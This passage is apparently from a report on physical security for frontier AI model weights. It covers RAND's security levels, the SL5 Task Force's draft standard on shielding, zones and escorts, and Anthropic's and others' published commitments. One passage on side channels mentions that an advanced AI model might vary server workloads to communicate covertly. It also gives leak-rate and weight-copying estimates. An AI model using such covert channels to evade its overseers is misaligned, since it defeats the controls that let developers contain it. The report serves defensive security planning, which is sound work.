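The second option is to keep the weights in sealed devices that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. RAND expects developers to use these devices to serve customers. It models the devices on hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that banks and others use to protect encryption keys. For the enclosure, RAND cites Security Level 6 of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which must be a mistake because the standard has only four levels. An assessor can't use this as a benchmark, but RAND also recommends asking the national security agencies for guidance.

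Finally, any system with access to the weights needs protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, some of its most closely held material. RAND refers developers to the technical specifications for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) and to the government for the full requirements. The government does not have to accredit the building, so a developer could in principle build to the specifications on its own. Thiergart and colleagues have since turned this requirement into detailed rules for AI data centers.

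When RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, the main obstacle was probably serving a model over the internet from such a secure site. The physical protections were less of a problem, since governments already have armed guards, shielded rooms and rules against working alone. RAND doubted that off-the-shelf products could protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and it knew of no existing version of the sealed devices. It also expected developers to need help from the national security community. RAND's more optimistic view in 2026 applies to sites with limited connectivity, which avoid much of this problem.

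### How RAND chose the measures and where experts disagree

RAND collected candidate measures from government guidance, security reports, academic research and its interviews, and assigned them to levels partly based on the attack scores. It then revised the lists over several rounds of consultation and looked for compromises where experts disagreed. It did not test the measures on real buildings, and nobody has shown that hourly sweeps stop a criminal gang or that 5% a year is low enough to stop a state.

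An assessor should therefore be flexible about methods. RAND accepts that a site may achieve the same goal in a slightly different way, so a camera system that reliably detects people might replace some patrols. RAND is stricter about gaps, because extra spending on network security does not make up for an unlocked door.

Experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more protection overall, some slightly less, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5, including over how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless this number falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND also found more agreement on which measures belong at each level than on which ones matter most, so a developer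 that can afford only half the measures would get little help from the levels in choosing among them.

Experts disagreed about physical measures again at a May 2025 workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, with ten participants in person and ten remote. Some experts with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced measures such as soundproofing and shielded facilities were necessary or worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential for defending against states. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was necessary and expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the cost for a particular organization.

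The intelligence experts may know about attacks that others don't. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is a good reason to take the intelligence experts' view seriously, although outsiders can't check it.

The workshop was about research ideas, so some of its conclusions may not apply to weights. Microphones, for example, are a greater threat to ideas, which people discuss aloud, than to weights. Shielding still matters for weights, because leaked signals can reveal an encryption key. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require radio shielding, perimeter sensors and tamper detection on server racks at level 4 for ideas, whereas SL4 for weights includes only basic protection against leaked signals. They accept that a developer may choose different levels for its weights and its ideas. But a training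 campus usually holds both, so a developer that wants level 4 for everything needs a shielded building one level earlier than it would under the rules for weights alone.

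## Enclosed zones, shielding and supervised entry in the SL5 Standard

RAND's SL5 relies on the US rules for SCIFs, but someone still has to work out how those rules apply to a hall with thousands of AI servers. The SL5 Task Force made a first attempt in March 2026 with version 0.1 of its SL5 Standard.

### A partial draft for slow decisions

The task force began work in March 2025. Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the think tank that hosts it. The task force wants US developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. About 100 people work on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and colocation providers. The draft's acknowledgments include the security chiefs of OpenAI and Fluidstack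 and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), though being named there does not imply endorsement.

The standard's text has barely changed since March. The *About* page (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in what appears to be a preview copy of the web edition dates the latest update to June 4, 2026, but still calls the standard version 0.1. In the same copy, the building rules in the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* and the list in its *Open Questions* match the original.

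Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls. A month earlier, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) had recommended this approach. The report found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training and that, outside classified settings, data-center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on leaked signals.

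The draft covers only measures that a developer has to plan years ahead, such as construction, hardware purchases and new ways of organizing staff. A developer can hire more guards in a few months, but can't easily add metal shielding to a finished server hall. Planning ahead matters now because companies are building so many AI data centers, and IAPS argued in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that those under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

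An assessor should not treat a control's absence from the SL5 Standard as permission to omit it. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's baseline for cloud systems that hold classified information up to Secret.

### From the fence to the Red Zone

Thiergart and colleagues want several layers of protection outside the protected rooms, so that guards are likely to notice an intruder before he reaches them. The layers may include a fence, access controls on the building and a controlled area around the rooms. They ask developers to consider these layers when choosing a site, since it is hard to add a wide buffer to a cramped plot later. The draft doesn't specify how many layers a site needs or how far the fence should be from the building.

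The Red Zone is inside these layers and must contain every system with network access to protected information. The rest of the building can be a Black Zone, which has no network path to that information. The names come from SCIF practice.

A Red Zone can also be an office. The protected network has no connection to outside networks, but it can link several sites, and the draft gives a remote office in San Francisco as an example. The developer has to build a room there to the same rules as the server hall, which makes it something like a SCIF. Researchers can then work in the city instead of moving to the desert where the data centers are, which Thiergart said in 2025 AI engineers don't want to do.

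A Weight Enclave is a smaller part of the protected network, within a Red Zone. Its machines have direct access to the weights because they train, fine-tune or run the model, or study its internal workings. They may run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. To send out more data than the enclave's output limit allows, staff must carry it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites sharing a training run could exchange drives once a day, but concede that such training may be infeasible.

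The Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must not open and must block radio signals and the view. Ducts, power cables and fire-suppression pipes may pass through the barrier only if it stays intact around them. Keeping it intact is harder in a data center than in an office because a server hall needs far more power and cooling.

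The walls must also meet one of two US soundproofing grades, Sound Group 3 or 4. At Group 3, someone outside may hear loud speech but can't understand it. Soundproofing probably matters more in offices and control rooms than in a server hall, where the fans drown out most conversation. Thin walls, like microphones, mainly put research ideas at risk, and as Thiergart noted, a useful secret can be a couple of lines of code.

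The developer does not have to follow all of ICD 705, the directive behind the SCIF rules. Which parts apply depends on the threats the developer plans for, but the draft does not list those parts, so an architect can't yet draw a floor plan from it.

### Doors, escorts and alarms

Every way in or out of a Red Zone goes through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, often called a mantrap. A person enters through the first door, which locks behind them. The second door opens only after the system has checked their identity with at least two kinds of proof, such as a badge and a fingerprint, and sensors have checked that nobody slipped in with them. The vestibule is also a convenient place to search people for drives as they leave, although the draft adds no search rule of its own.

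Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees (SenL-1) to the custodians of the weights (SenL-5). Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and staff at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the developer logs everything they do.

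The rule is ambiguous about whether a visitor counts as one of the two people. A cooling technician and an escort make two, but only the escort is authorized to be there unescorted. The safer reading is that the technician doesn't count, so each repair occupies two of the developer's most trusted employees.

The rule is even more awkward in an office. Researchers who use the protected network must work in a Red Zone, and most of them will presumably not be custodians of the weights. Taken literally, the draft requires someone to escort them all day, even at their desks. Thiergart and colleagues may have had server halls in mind, but they make no exception for offices.

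Sensors must cover every entry point, and motion detectors must cover the space inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock everything in government-approved containers before leaving the room, and within 5 minutes otherwise. The draft doesn't specify which limit applies to servers, but a running server is not an approved container, so planners should assume the 5-minute limit.

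The difference between five and 15 minutes could decide whether a theft succeeds. Suppose an intruder gets a machine to copy decrypted weights to a drive that writes two gigabytes per second. He would have 600 gigabytes after five minutes and 1.8 terabytes after 15, or 90% of the two-terabyte model described earlier. But a five-minute limit is hard to meet on a large campus, because a guard jogging at 10 kilometers per hour covers about 830 meters in that time and must also pass through the vestibule. Neither limit would stop someone from planting a small device, which can take seconds, so guards would also need to search the area after an alarm.

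All equipment in a Red Zone must use wired connections, and technicians must physically remove or disable any wireless parts. The draft also bans cameras, microphones and video conferencing. The ban appears under a control for collaboration equipment, so it is probably meant for webcams and not security cameras, but the wording covers both. An operator that relies on cameras to watch its server halls would need to find out whether they are allowed before designing the alarm system.

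### Armored routes for encrypted traffic

A cable that leaves the Red Zone is easier to reach than one inside it, so traffic from a Weight Enclave must travel in a protected distribution system, a hardened conduit with tamper alarms. The normal SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues also require it for encrypted traffic, including traffic between two buildings on the same campus.

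The SL5 Standard doesn't explain why, but someone who taps an encrypted cable can store the traffic and decrypt it later if he steals the key. He might also know of a flaw in the encryption equipment, which is plausible for an attacker years ahead of public knowledge.

Hardened conduits are practical across a campus but hardly over the distance from Texas to San Francisco. Links between distant sites pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, each from a different manufacturer, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The draft leaves unclear how these two rules fit together when a researcher in the San Francisco office reads output from an enclave in Texas. Read strictly, it requires a conduit the whole way, because this is enclave traffic outside a Red Zone. But the draft's summary mentions conduits only for "nearby connections", which suggests that long links are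 exempt. The task force also doubts that any long-distance link can be made safe against a state, even with several encryption devices.

### What equipment leaks

Chips compute by switching electric currents on and off. Each change in current creates a changing electromagnetic field, and nearby wires act as small antennas. Different data cause different patterns of switching, so the field carries traces of the data. The same patterns appear in the server's power draw and travel along its power cable. Some components also make faint sounds as the current changes. TEMPEST protections target all of these leaks.

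Leaks can also be deliberate. Malware could vary a server's workload in a pattern that an accomplice outside can read. Thiergart and colleagues mention that an advanced AI model might do the same to communicate covertly.

The Shannon–Hartley theorem limits how much information an attacker can get this way. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* uses it to analyze leaks from server racks. The theorem gives the maximum rate C in bits per second:

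C = B × log₂(1 + SNR)

B is the bandwidth of the channel in hertz, which determines how many separate pulses can get through each second. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the background noise. Shielding weakens the signal that reaches the eavesdropper but not the background noise.

For example, an unshielded channel might have a bandwidth of one megahertz and a signal as strong as the noise. Shielding of 100 decibels would divide the signal's power by 10 billion.

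| | No shielding | 100 decibels of shielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Maximum rate | 1 million bits per second | 0.00014 bits per second |
| Time to leak a 32-byte key | Under a thousandth of a second | About 3 weeks |
| Time to leak a two-terabyte model | About 6 months | About 3.5 billion years |

These figures are best cases for the attacker because they assume a deliberate transmitter with perfect coding. An accidental leak would normally reveal much less. The table still shows why keys are a likelier target than whole weights. Shielding rules out stealing the model by radio, but a patient attacker could still, in theory, steal a key. Replacing keys every few days would help, because each key would expire before even a perfect transmitter could finish sending it.

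Weaker measures may be enough to protect the weights alone. MIRI argues that operators could afford the components to retrofit racks so that leaks outside the monitored optical links are capped at around kilobits per second. It bases this on cost and physics and did not test it on real racks. At one kilobit per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second.

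### Shielded rooms and racks

A metal enclosure blocks radio signals because the incoming field drives currents in the metal that largely cancel it on the other side. The enclosure must have no significant gaps. At 10 gigahertz, the top of the range in the draft, the wavelength is three centimeters, so even a narrow slit beside a door can let a lot of the signal through. This is another reason to build a Red Zone as a continuous box and to shield it during construction instead of afterward. Power cables could also carry signals through the wall. Dedicated power conditioning filters and smooths the supply so that someone measuring the line outside can't see how the servers' demand changes from moment to moment.

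For these measures, Thiergart and colleagues cite the US document TEMPEST/1-92. Judging by its title, it sets laboratory tests for electromagnetic leaks, so a builder will need other guidance for constructing the walls.

Shielding the room protects against people outside it but not against a device hidden inside, so machines that process protected models in a Weight Enclave also need shielded racks. These racks must meet the NSA's specification 94-106 or an equivalent. The draft summarizes the specification as 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Other racks need shielding only if the developer decides the threat justifies it.

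If all 27,500 servers in the earlier example belonged to Weight Enclaves, with eight to a rack, the developer would need more than 3,400 shielded racks. Power, coolant and optical fiber have to enter each rack without breaking the shield. Technicians also have to open the racks for repairs, which suspends the protection and can damage the seals.

### What the draft leaves undecided

The task force has not decided how much shielding a site needs. It is considering a reduced specification for the racks and has not said which TEMPEST zone a Red Zone falls into. TEMPEST zones reflect how close an eavesdropper could get. Distance can partly replace shielding. In open air, a signal is 10,000 times weaker at one kilometer than at 10 meters, a drop of 40 decibels. Under an older US defense rule, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *ECTC-1*, officials reviewed each site individually, considering its location,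 how near the threat was, how much sensitive information the site processed and who controlled the grounds. A certified TEMPEST specialist carried out or checked the review. A campus with a wide fenced buffer might need less shielding than an office with unknown neighbors above and below.

It is also an open question whether a Weight Enclave should have its own racks, its own room or its own building. With separate racks, the enclave could share a hall with less sensitive machines, so the shielding and locks on each rack would have to provide most of the protection. A separate building would need more space and duplicate equipment, but would keep most people away from the weights.

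The risk from other tenants makes a separate building more attractive. Shah and Feldman (2026) warned in September that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same data centers, where a tenant could plant a spying device nearby or alter hardware. A single-tenant campus avoids this problem, but the landlord's contractors remain a risk.

Whether Red Zones can share power, cooling and fire suppression is unsettled, and the answer also affects the layout. A shared power line could carry leaked signals from one Red Zone to another, and a saboteur could stop the servers in both through a shared cooling plant. Separate systems for each zone would address both problems but would need more land and equipment.

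These questions are uncomfortable to leave open in a document about early decisions, because the answers determine the floor plan, the thickness of the shield and the number of cooling plants, all of which are hard to change later. A developer that starts building now has to guess, and the cautious guess would be to build a separate structure for the weights with its own cooling and to leave room for full-specification racks.

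Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether a developer's own security chief can credibly certify the building, as the draft allows.

### Where it differs from RAND's SL5

| | RAND's SL5 (2024) | SL5 Standard, version 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | Equivalent to Top Secret/SCI | Continuous enclosure, no windows, specified soundproofing |
| Shielding | No figure | 100 decibels for racks in Weight Enclaves |
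| Guards | Several armed guards at all times | No number, but response within 5 or 15 minutes |
| Entry | Nobody works alone | Nobody works alone, and only SenL-5 staff enter unescorted |
| Cables | Limits on data leaving | Limits on data leaving, plus armored routes |
| Hardware inspections | Perhaps weekly | Before first use and periodically |
| Remote research | Not allowed | Allowed from another Red Zone |
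| Service to the public | Allowed from sealed devices | Not possible from the protected network |
| Data leaving | At most 50 gigabytes per month | The developer sets the limit |

The draft is much more useful to an architect than RAND's single instruction to match Top Secret/SCI protection. It is also stricter about cables, escorts and, above all, outside connections. RAND expects developers to serve customers from sealed devices, while Thiergart and colleagues allow no external connections. In 2025, Thiergart asked whether a developer could keep running its models for users at SL5. Under the draft, it could do so only inside the protected network. This suits a developer whose best models mostly do AI research for its own staff. A developer that depends on sales to the public would have to offer customers other models or run a separate kind of site for them.

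The draft probably looks looser in some places because its scope is narrow. Hiring armed guards or scheduling weekly inspections doesn't take years, so a later version could easily include these measures. It could just as easily include another of RAND's SL5 measures, bodyguards and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material, which makes them harder to threaten or extort.

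RAND wants researchers to come to the isolated network in person, while Thiergart and colleagues let them work from a distant office over encrypted links. Remote access makes the work far easier to staff, but gives an attacker more buildings to enter and long cables to tap. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends largely on the unanswered question about long-distance links.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, approached the same attacker differently. They listed the losses to prevent, then removed every step and feature the data center could do without. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, few staff on site and tight limits on what anyone may bring in, and it tolerates delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". Their slides describe a design exercise, not a working building,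 but RAND's August 2026 plan for running finished models relies on similar restrictions, along with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction.

A site like this would need fewer escorts and vestibules because fewer people would have reason to enter. The task force can't remove nearly as much from a training campus, so it has to supervise more people and protect more connections.

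## What AI developers have published about physical protection

The SL5 Standard describes how to stop the most capable states, but frontier developers publicly promise far less. Anthropic's security standard covers criminals, activists and corporate spies, and excludes governments that specifically target the company. The physical controls it lists are mostly for offices, although Anthropic's weights are mostly in other companies' data centers.

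Developers' documents mix controls that already exist with plans for later and recommendations to the whole industry. Only existing controls protect a building today, so an assessor should sort the statements before comparing any of them with RAND's levels. Anthropic's main statements on physical protection sort as follows:

| Kind of statement | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Controls in place | Layered office security, monitoring, guest management and secure destruction of storage media (2025) |
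| Plans | Sweeps for hidden devices and intruders, and tests of physical security (2024, non-binding); goals for data-center physical security (target: July 2027) |
| Recommendations to the industry | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 once models reach certain capabilities (2026) |

### Whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In earlier versions, a model's capabilities determined which set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), it required. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It was concerned that a model requiring ASL-3 might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

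The security part of ASL-3 is meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) lists the attackers covered: hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excludes state programs that target it specifically, for example by recruiting an insider, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws.

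Anthropic includes RAND's 2024 report in the guidance it aims to follow, but does not assign ASL-3 a RAND level. The outside attackers ASL-3 covers roughly match RAND's OC3, and most of the state attackers it excludes would be OC4 or OC5. However, ASL-3 is weaker than SL3 on insiders. RAND's OC3 includes an insider who abuses existing access, whereas ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has access to systems that process weights or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic promises protection only against "basic" insiders, who can do neither. The distinction depends on access rather than skill, so a junior engineer with routine access counts as sophisticated.

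Anthropic adopted this exclusion on May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the policy's changelog, Anthropic argued that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) than through theft. It also said that relatively few employees could steal the model, so they add little to the risk.

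This reasoning applies better to a thief who keeps the weights than to one who publishes them. A single employee could give everyone an unguarded model by posting the weights online. Meta's earlier leak, which began with people who had received the weights legitimately, shows that this can happen.

Anthropic has kept roughly the same scope since. Its August 2026 risk report still excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new attack chains, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the report, Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't stop such attackers and says that no other frontier developer can either.

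### Detailed controls for offices, few for data centers

Anthropic considered six routes an attacker might take. The physical attacks it describes are breaking into offices to steal equipment or plant surveillance devices, and coercing employees. It does not mention breaking into data centers, which come up only indirectly, through attacks on cloud providers and on servers reachable over the internet.

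Anthropic's physical controls are layered office security, monitoring, guest management and procedures for destroying storage media. It buys hardware from a restricted list of vetted vendors and manages how its laptops are configured. In an earlier plan, its hardware purchasing rules mainly covered employees' computers and accessories, not AI servers. Destroying old media would address discarded drives, which RAND counts as a form of direct access, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the procedures cover drives that a cloud provider owns.

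Some of the other controls are less physical than they sound. Under "two-party control", an employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. The approval expires automatically. This makes a stolen password much less useful, but the second person doesn't have to be physically present, and someone who opens a server and reads its memory doesn't need approval at all. RAND's SL5 rule against working alone also covers that kind of attack.

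Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights. In 2025, it called these limits preliminary and did not publish a rate, so outsiders cannot compare them with RAND's suggested 5% a year. It expected to reach rates low enough to make it very hard for an attacker to copy a model undetected.

An October 2024 plan from Anthropic came closer to RAND's SL3. The plan, which is still on the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), describes regular searches for hidden surveillance devices, regular sweeps for intruders, and exercises in which testers try to defeat the physical security. RAND asks for all three at SL3. But Anthropic labeled the plan non-binding, set no intervals for the sweeps, and referred only to "physical spaces" and "premises", which could mean offices, data centers or both.

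The 2025 activation report does not mention the sweeps. The omission is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped them, because the report describes only some of more than 100 new controls. But because of it, an assessor can't give credit for the sweeps without asking Anthropic for records, such as the dates of recent searches and what the searchers found.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* has even less on buildings. Its ten controls all concern networks, software, accounts and approvals, and include limits on outgoing data, two-party approval, hardware security keys and restrictions on where weights may sit in cloud storage. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weak points would help a thief, but the redactions prevent outsiders from judging how complete even the listed controls are.

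Anthropic also holds several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, both of which required outside audits. The activation report does not identify which buildings the auditors visited. An assessor should ask for the scope of each audit before treating a certificate as evidence about a particular data center.

### What Anthropic asks of its hosts

A developer that rents its machines needs the host to provide most of the physical security. Anthropic's policy addressed this in 2025 by requiring the company to document how its models meet the ASL-3 criteria in a partner's environment. In the activation report, Anthropic says that partners must have "equivalent security controls" and gives examples:

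- multi-factor authentication and access based on a person's role
- review of code by several people
- checks that nobody has altered software or data
- "logical separation", which means separating systems through software
- protection against insider threats
- audit logs and penetration testing
- approval before anyone gets access to model deployments.

Protection against insiders could include guards, cameras and escorts, but Anthropic doesn't mention any of these for hosts or ask for a separate room. Logical separation keeps customers' software apart but doesn't stop a technician from opening the wrong rack.

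The report also doesn't explain how Anthropic checks its hosts. It describes audits and penetration tests of Anthropic's own program, and the older ASL-2 standard calls for regular reviews of suppliers' security. Neither shows whether anyone from Anthropic has walked through a host's building, seen its entry logs or tested its guards. A contract might give Anthropic the right to do these things, but the published documents don't confirm it.

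In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that this gap put Anthropic in breach of its policy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude in many cloud regions, so copies of its weights are probably in many of their data centers. A senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to extract the weights. The team would have almost unlimited physical access, and could alter the entry logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it controlled. ASL-3 covers corporate espionage teams, so Habryka concluded that Anthropic had promised protection against this attack that it probably couldn't provide. He doubted that Anthropic had access to the hosts' cameras or to tamper-proof entry logs, and thought it would struggle to verify either.

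Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections apply in every deployment environment, including clouds, but said he couldn't discuss specific partners. He later responded to Habryka's concern by citing the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Another Anthropic employee agreed that an attack backed by a host's executives was out of scope, and doubted that hosting companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners.

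The disagreement was largely about who counts as an insider. Habryka took insiders to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people with the relevant access. He estimated that including people at the hosts would raise the number to 2,000 or 3,000. The Anthropic employee replied that far fewer people at partner companies are authorized to access the weights. But the policy defined insiders by their access to the systems that process the weights, which a data-center technician can have without being authorized to see the weights.

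Habryka's scenario is fairly unlikely, since a host that got caught would lose many customers besides Anthropic. He guessed there was about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The definition of an insider matters more for ordinary technicians. Suppose a criminal gang bribes someone who replaces failed servers at a leased campus. The attack is out of scope if the technician counts as an insider with access to machines that process weights. But if only Anthropic's own employees count as insiders, he is an outsider working for a criminal group, and ASL-3 protections should stop him. At least one Anthropic employee understood ASL-3 to cover partner staff who have physical access but no authorized access to weights. An assessor should get a written answer from Anthropic, because the two readings require very different protection at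 the host's building.

The range of hosts has also grown since that argument and now includes SpaceXAI. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security is unevenly developed. It also expects thieves to become more interested in weights as it closes off other ways to use its models without safeguards.

### How Anthropic's 2026 revisions changed its commitments

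GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the older policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe.

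The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. It mentions RAND's SL4 for two kinds of model, and in both cases only as a recommendation to the industry:

| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans for its own security | What Anthropic recommends to the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
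| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research projects and close monitoring of internal AI development | Security roughly at SL4 |

ASL-3, as Anthropic describes it, requires much less of a building than SL4 does. For data centers, it has no equivalent of SL4's separate room or its bans on devices and third parties. Anthropic's own policy could therefore allow it to use a host's ordinary server hall to run a model that automates AI research.

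The recommendation could become binding in one situation, when Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead and that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. Anthropic then commits to delay development until it can make a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its leading competitors can make such arguments, Anthropic commits to match their overall level of risk reduction. Neither commitment applies in a close race with less careful competitors, which is probably also when theft is most tempting, because a stolen model could put a trailing developer in the lead.

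Anthropic also recommends matching security to the strongest plausible attackers that no credible safety regime covers. Companies covered by such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. This would make it easier to rent from a competitor like SpaceXAI, but only if the regime existed and the competitor followed it. Either way, the host would use the same contractors, and they would have the same access to the machines.

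### A security experiment that left out the building

The 2026 policy introduced a roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic describes as targets to grade itself against rather than hard commitments. In February, Anthropic considered building a small mock research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and "commensurate physical security controls". It had begun the project by April. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the aim was to learn what its main work would look like under this level of security and how much productivity it would lose.

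In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase to September so that its staff could work on more immediate improvements. After early discussions, it was also skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure lost productivity, but it had not focused on the physical controls.

The experiment should therefore be a fairly good guide to what researchers lose without internet access, but a poor one to what they lose when they also have to leave their phones outside, pass through a vestibule and work alongside an escort. An estimate that considered only the network would probably understate how much SL5 would reduce productivity.

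Anthropic now plans to put some systems for running finished models into isolated environments soon. This plan can be reconciled with the company's doubts in May, because a finished model needs much less outside access than a research team does.

In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) added data-center physical security to its roadmap, saying the subject matters more as its own data-center construction grows. The goal is part of a broader list of security improvements, and Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of them by July 1, 2027, so it could meet that target without making some of the physical improvements. The goal may do little to protect buildings that Amazon or SpaceXAI controls, since Anthropic's stated reason for it is its own construction.

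Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, before the July 2027 target date. Designers of new sites, such as those Theseus is planning, may also settle the layout before that date, so the physical goals will help these sites most if Anthropic gives the landlord its requirements now.

### Other developers' frameworks

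OpenAI has named more protections for buildings than Anthropic has. In a 2024 post on secure infrastructure for advanced AI, it listed fortification, round-the-clock monitoring, bans on carrying data-bearing devices in or out, and two-person rules. These resemble measures from RAND's SL4 and SL5. But OpenAI was describing what it thought advanced AI would need, not what existed in the data centers it was renting, so the list is not evidence of the protections at Abilene.

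Google DeepMind used RAND's scale more directly in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended security at about SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction and about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Like Anthropic, it addressed these recommendations to the whole field and said its own adoption of them might depend on what others did.

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, stated in its 2025 risk framework that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its models. This is stronger than a recommendation because it describes security already in place, but it covers roughly the same attackers as ASL-3 and excludes states. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would restrict access to a high-risk model to a core research team and protect the model against theft. Microsoft and Amazon also have frameworks for their own models,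 but their documents about their data centers are more useful for judging a site.

### What California and the EU add

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other subjects, their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. Weights count as unreleased if the developer keeps them to itself, even when customers use the model online. The law does not list fences, guards or room standards, and developers may redact details from the published framework to protect their security. Anthropic handles its SB 53 obligations in compliance documents separate from its scaling policy.

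SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer might therefore never report a burglary under this provision if the thief copied a model and kept it secret. Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation in June 2026 that would count any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights as an incident.

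The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can sign the EU's 2025 code of practice to help show that they comply. The code calls for a security goal that specifies which attackers the company intends to stop, including insiders. It also calls for limiting physical access to data centers to people who need it, and regularly inspecting these sites for unauthorized people and devices.

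These measures resemble parts of RAND's SL3 but lack the two barriers and the hourly and monthly intervals. A signatory that inspected its data center once a year could argue that it was doing so regularly. Signatories explain their approach in a safety and security framework. They send the full framework to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. The evaluation group METR (2025) has written an example framework based mainly on the code.

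The AI Act refers to the model's infrastructure, not infrastructure the provider owns, so renting the building probably does not remove the duty to protect it. A developer in a leased hall still needs someone to inspect the hall, and the host might not let the developer's own staff do it.

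## What hyperscalers document about their buildings

The companies that run data centers publish more about physical security than the developers that rent from them. Google, AWS, Microsoft and Oracle each describe how they control entry, watch their server rooms and dispose of old drives. Meta, which builds mostly for its own use, describes much less.

The descriptions are meant to reassure commercial customers. AWS offers *Data Center Controls* to help customers meet audit and regulatory requirements. Oracle (2024) includes a standard disclaimer warning customers not to rely on its security paper when deciding what to buy. The companies describe their data centers in general terms, so an assessor can learn what a typical site has but not what is in place at New Carlisle or Abilene.

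### From Google's fence to its disk crusher

Of the hyperscalers, Google describes the route through a building most clearly. Its *Protecting the world’s data with industry-leading security* divides the site into six layers, starting with signs and a fence at the property line. The second layer has an anti-climb fence, a vehicle crash barrier, thermal cameras with overlapping views and guards who patrol around the clock. The crash barrier is supposed to stop a fully loaded truck, according to the trade site ServeTheHome.

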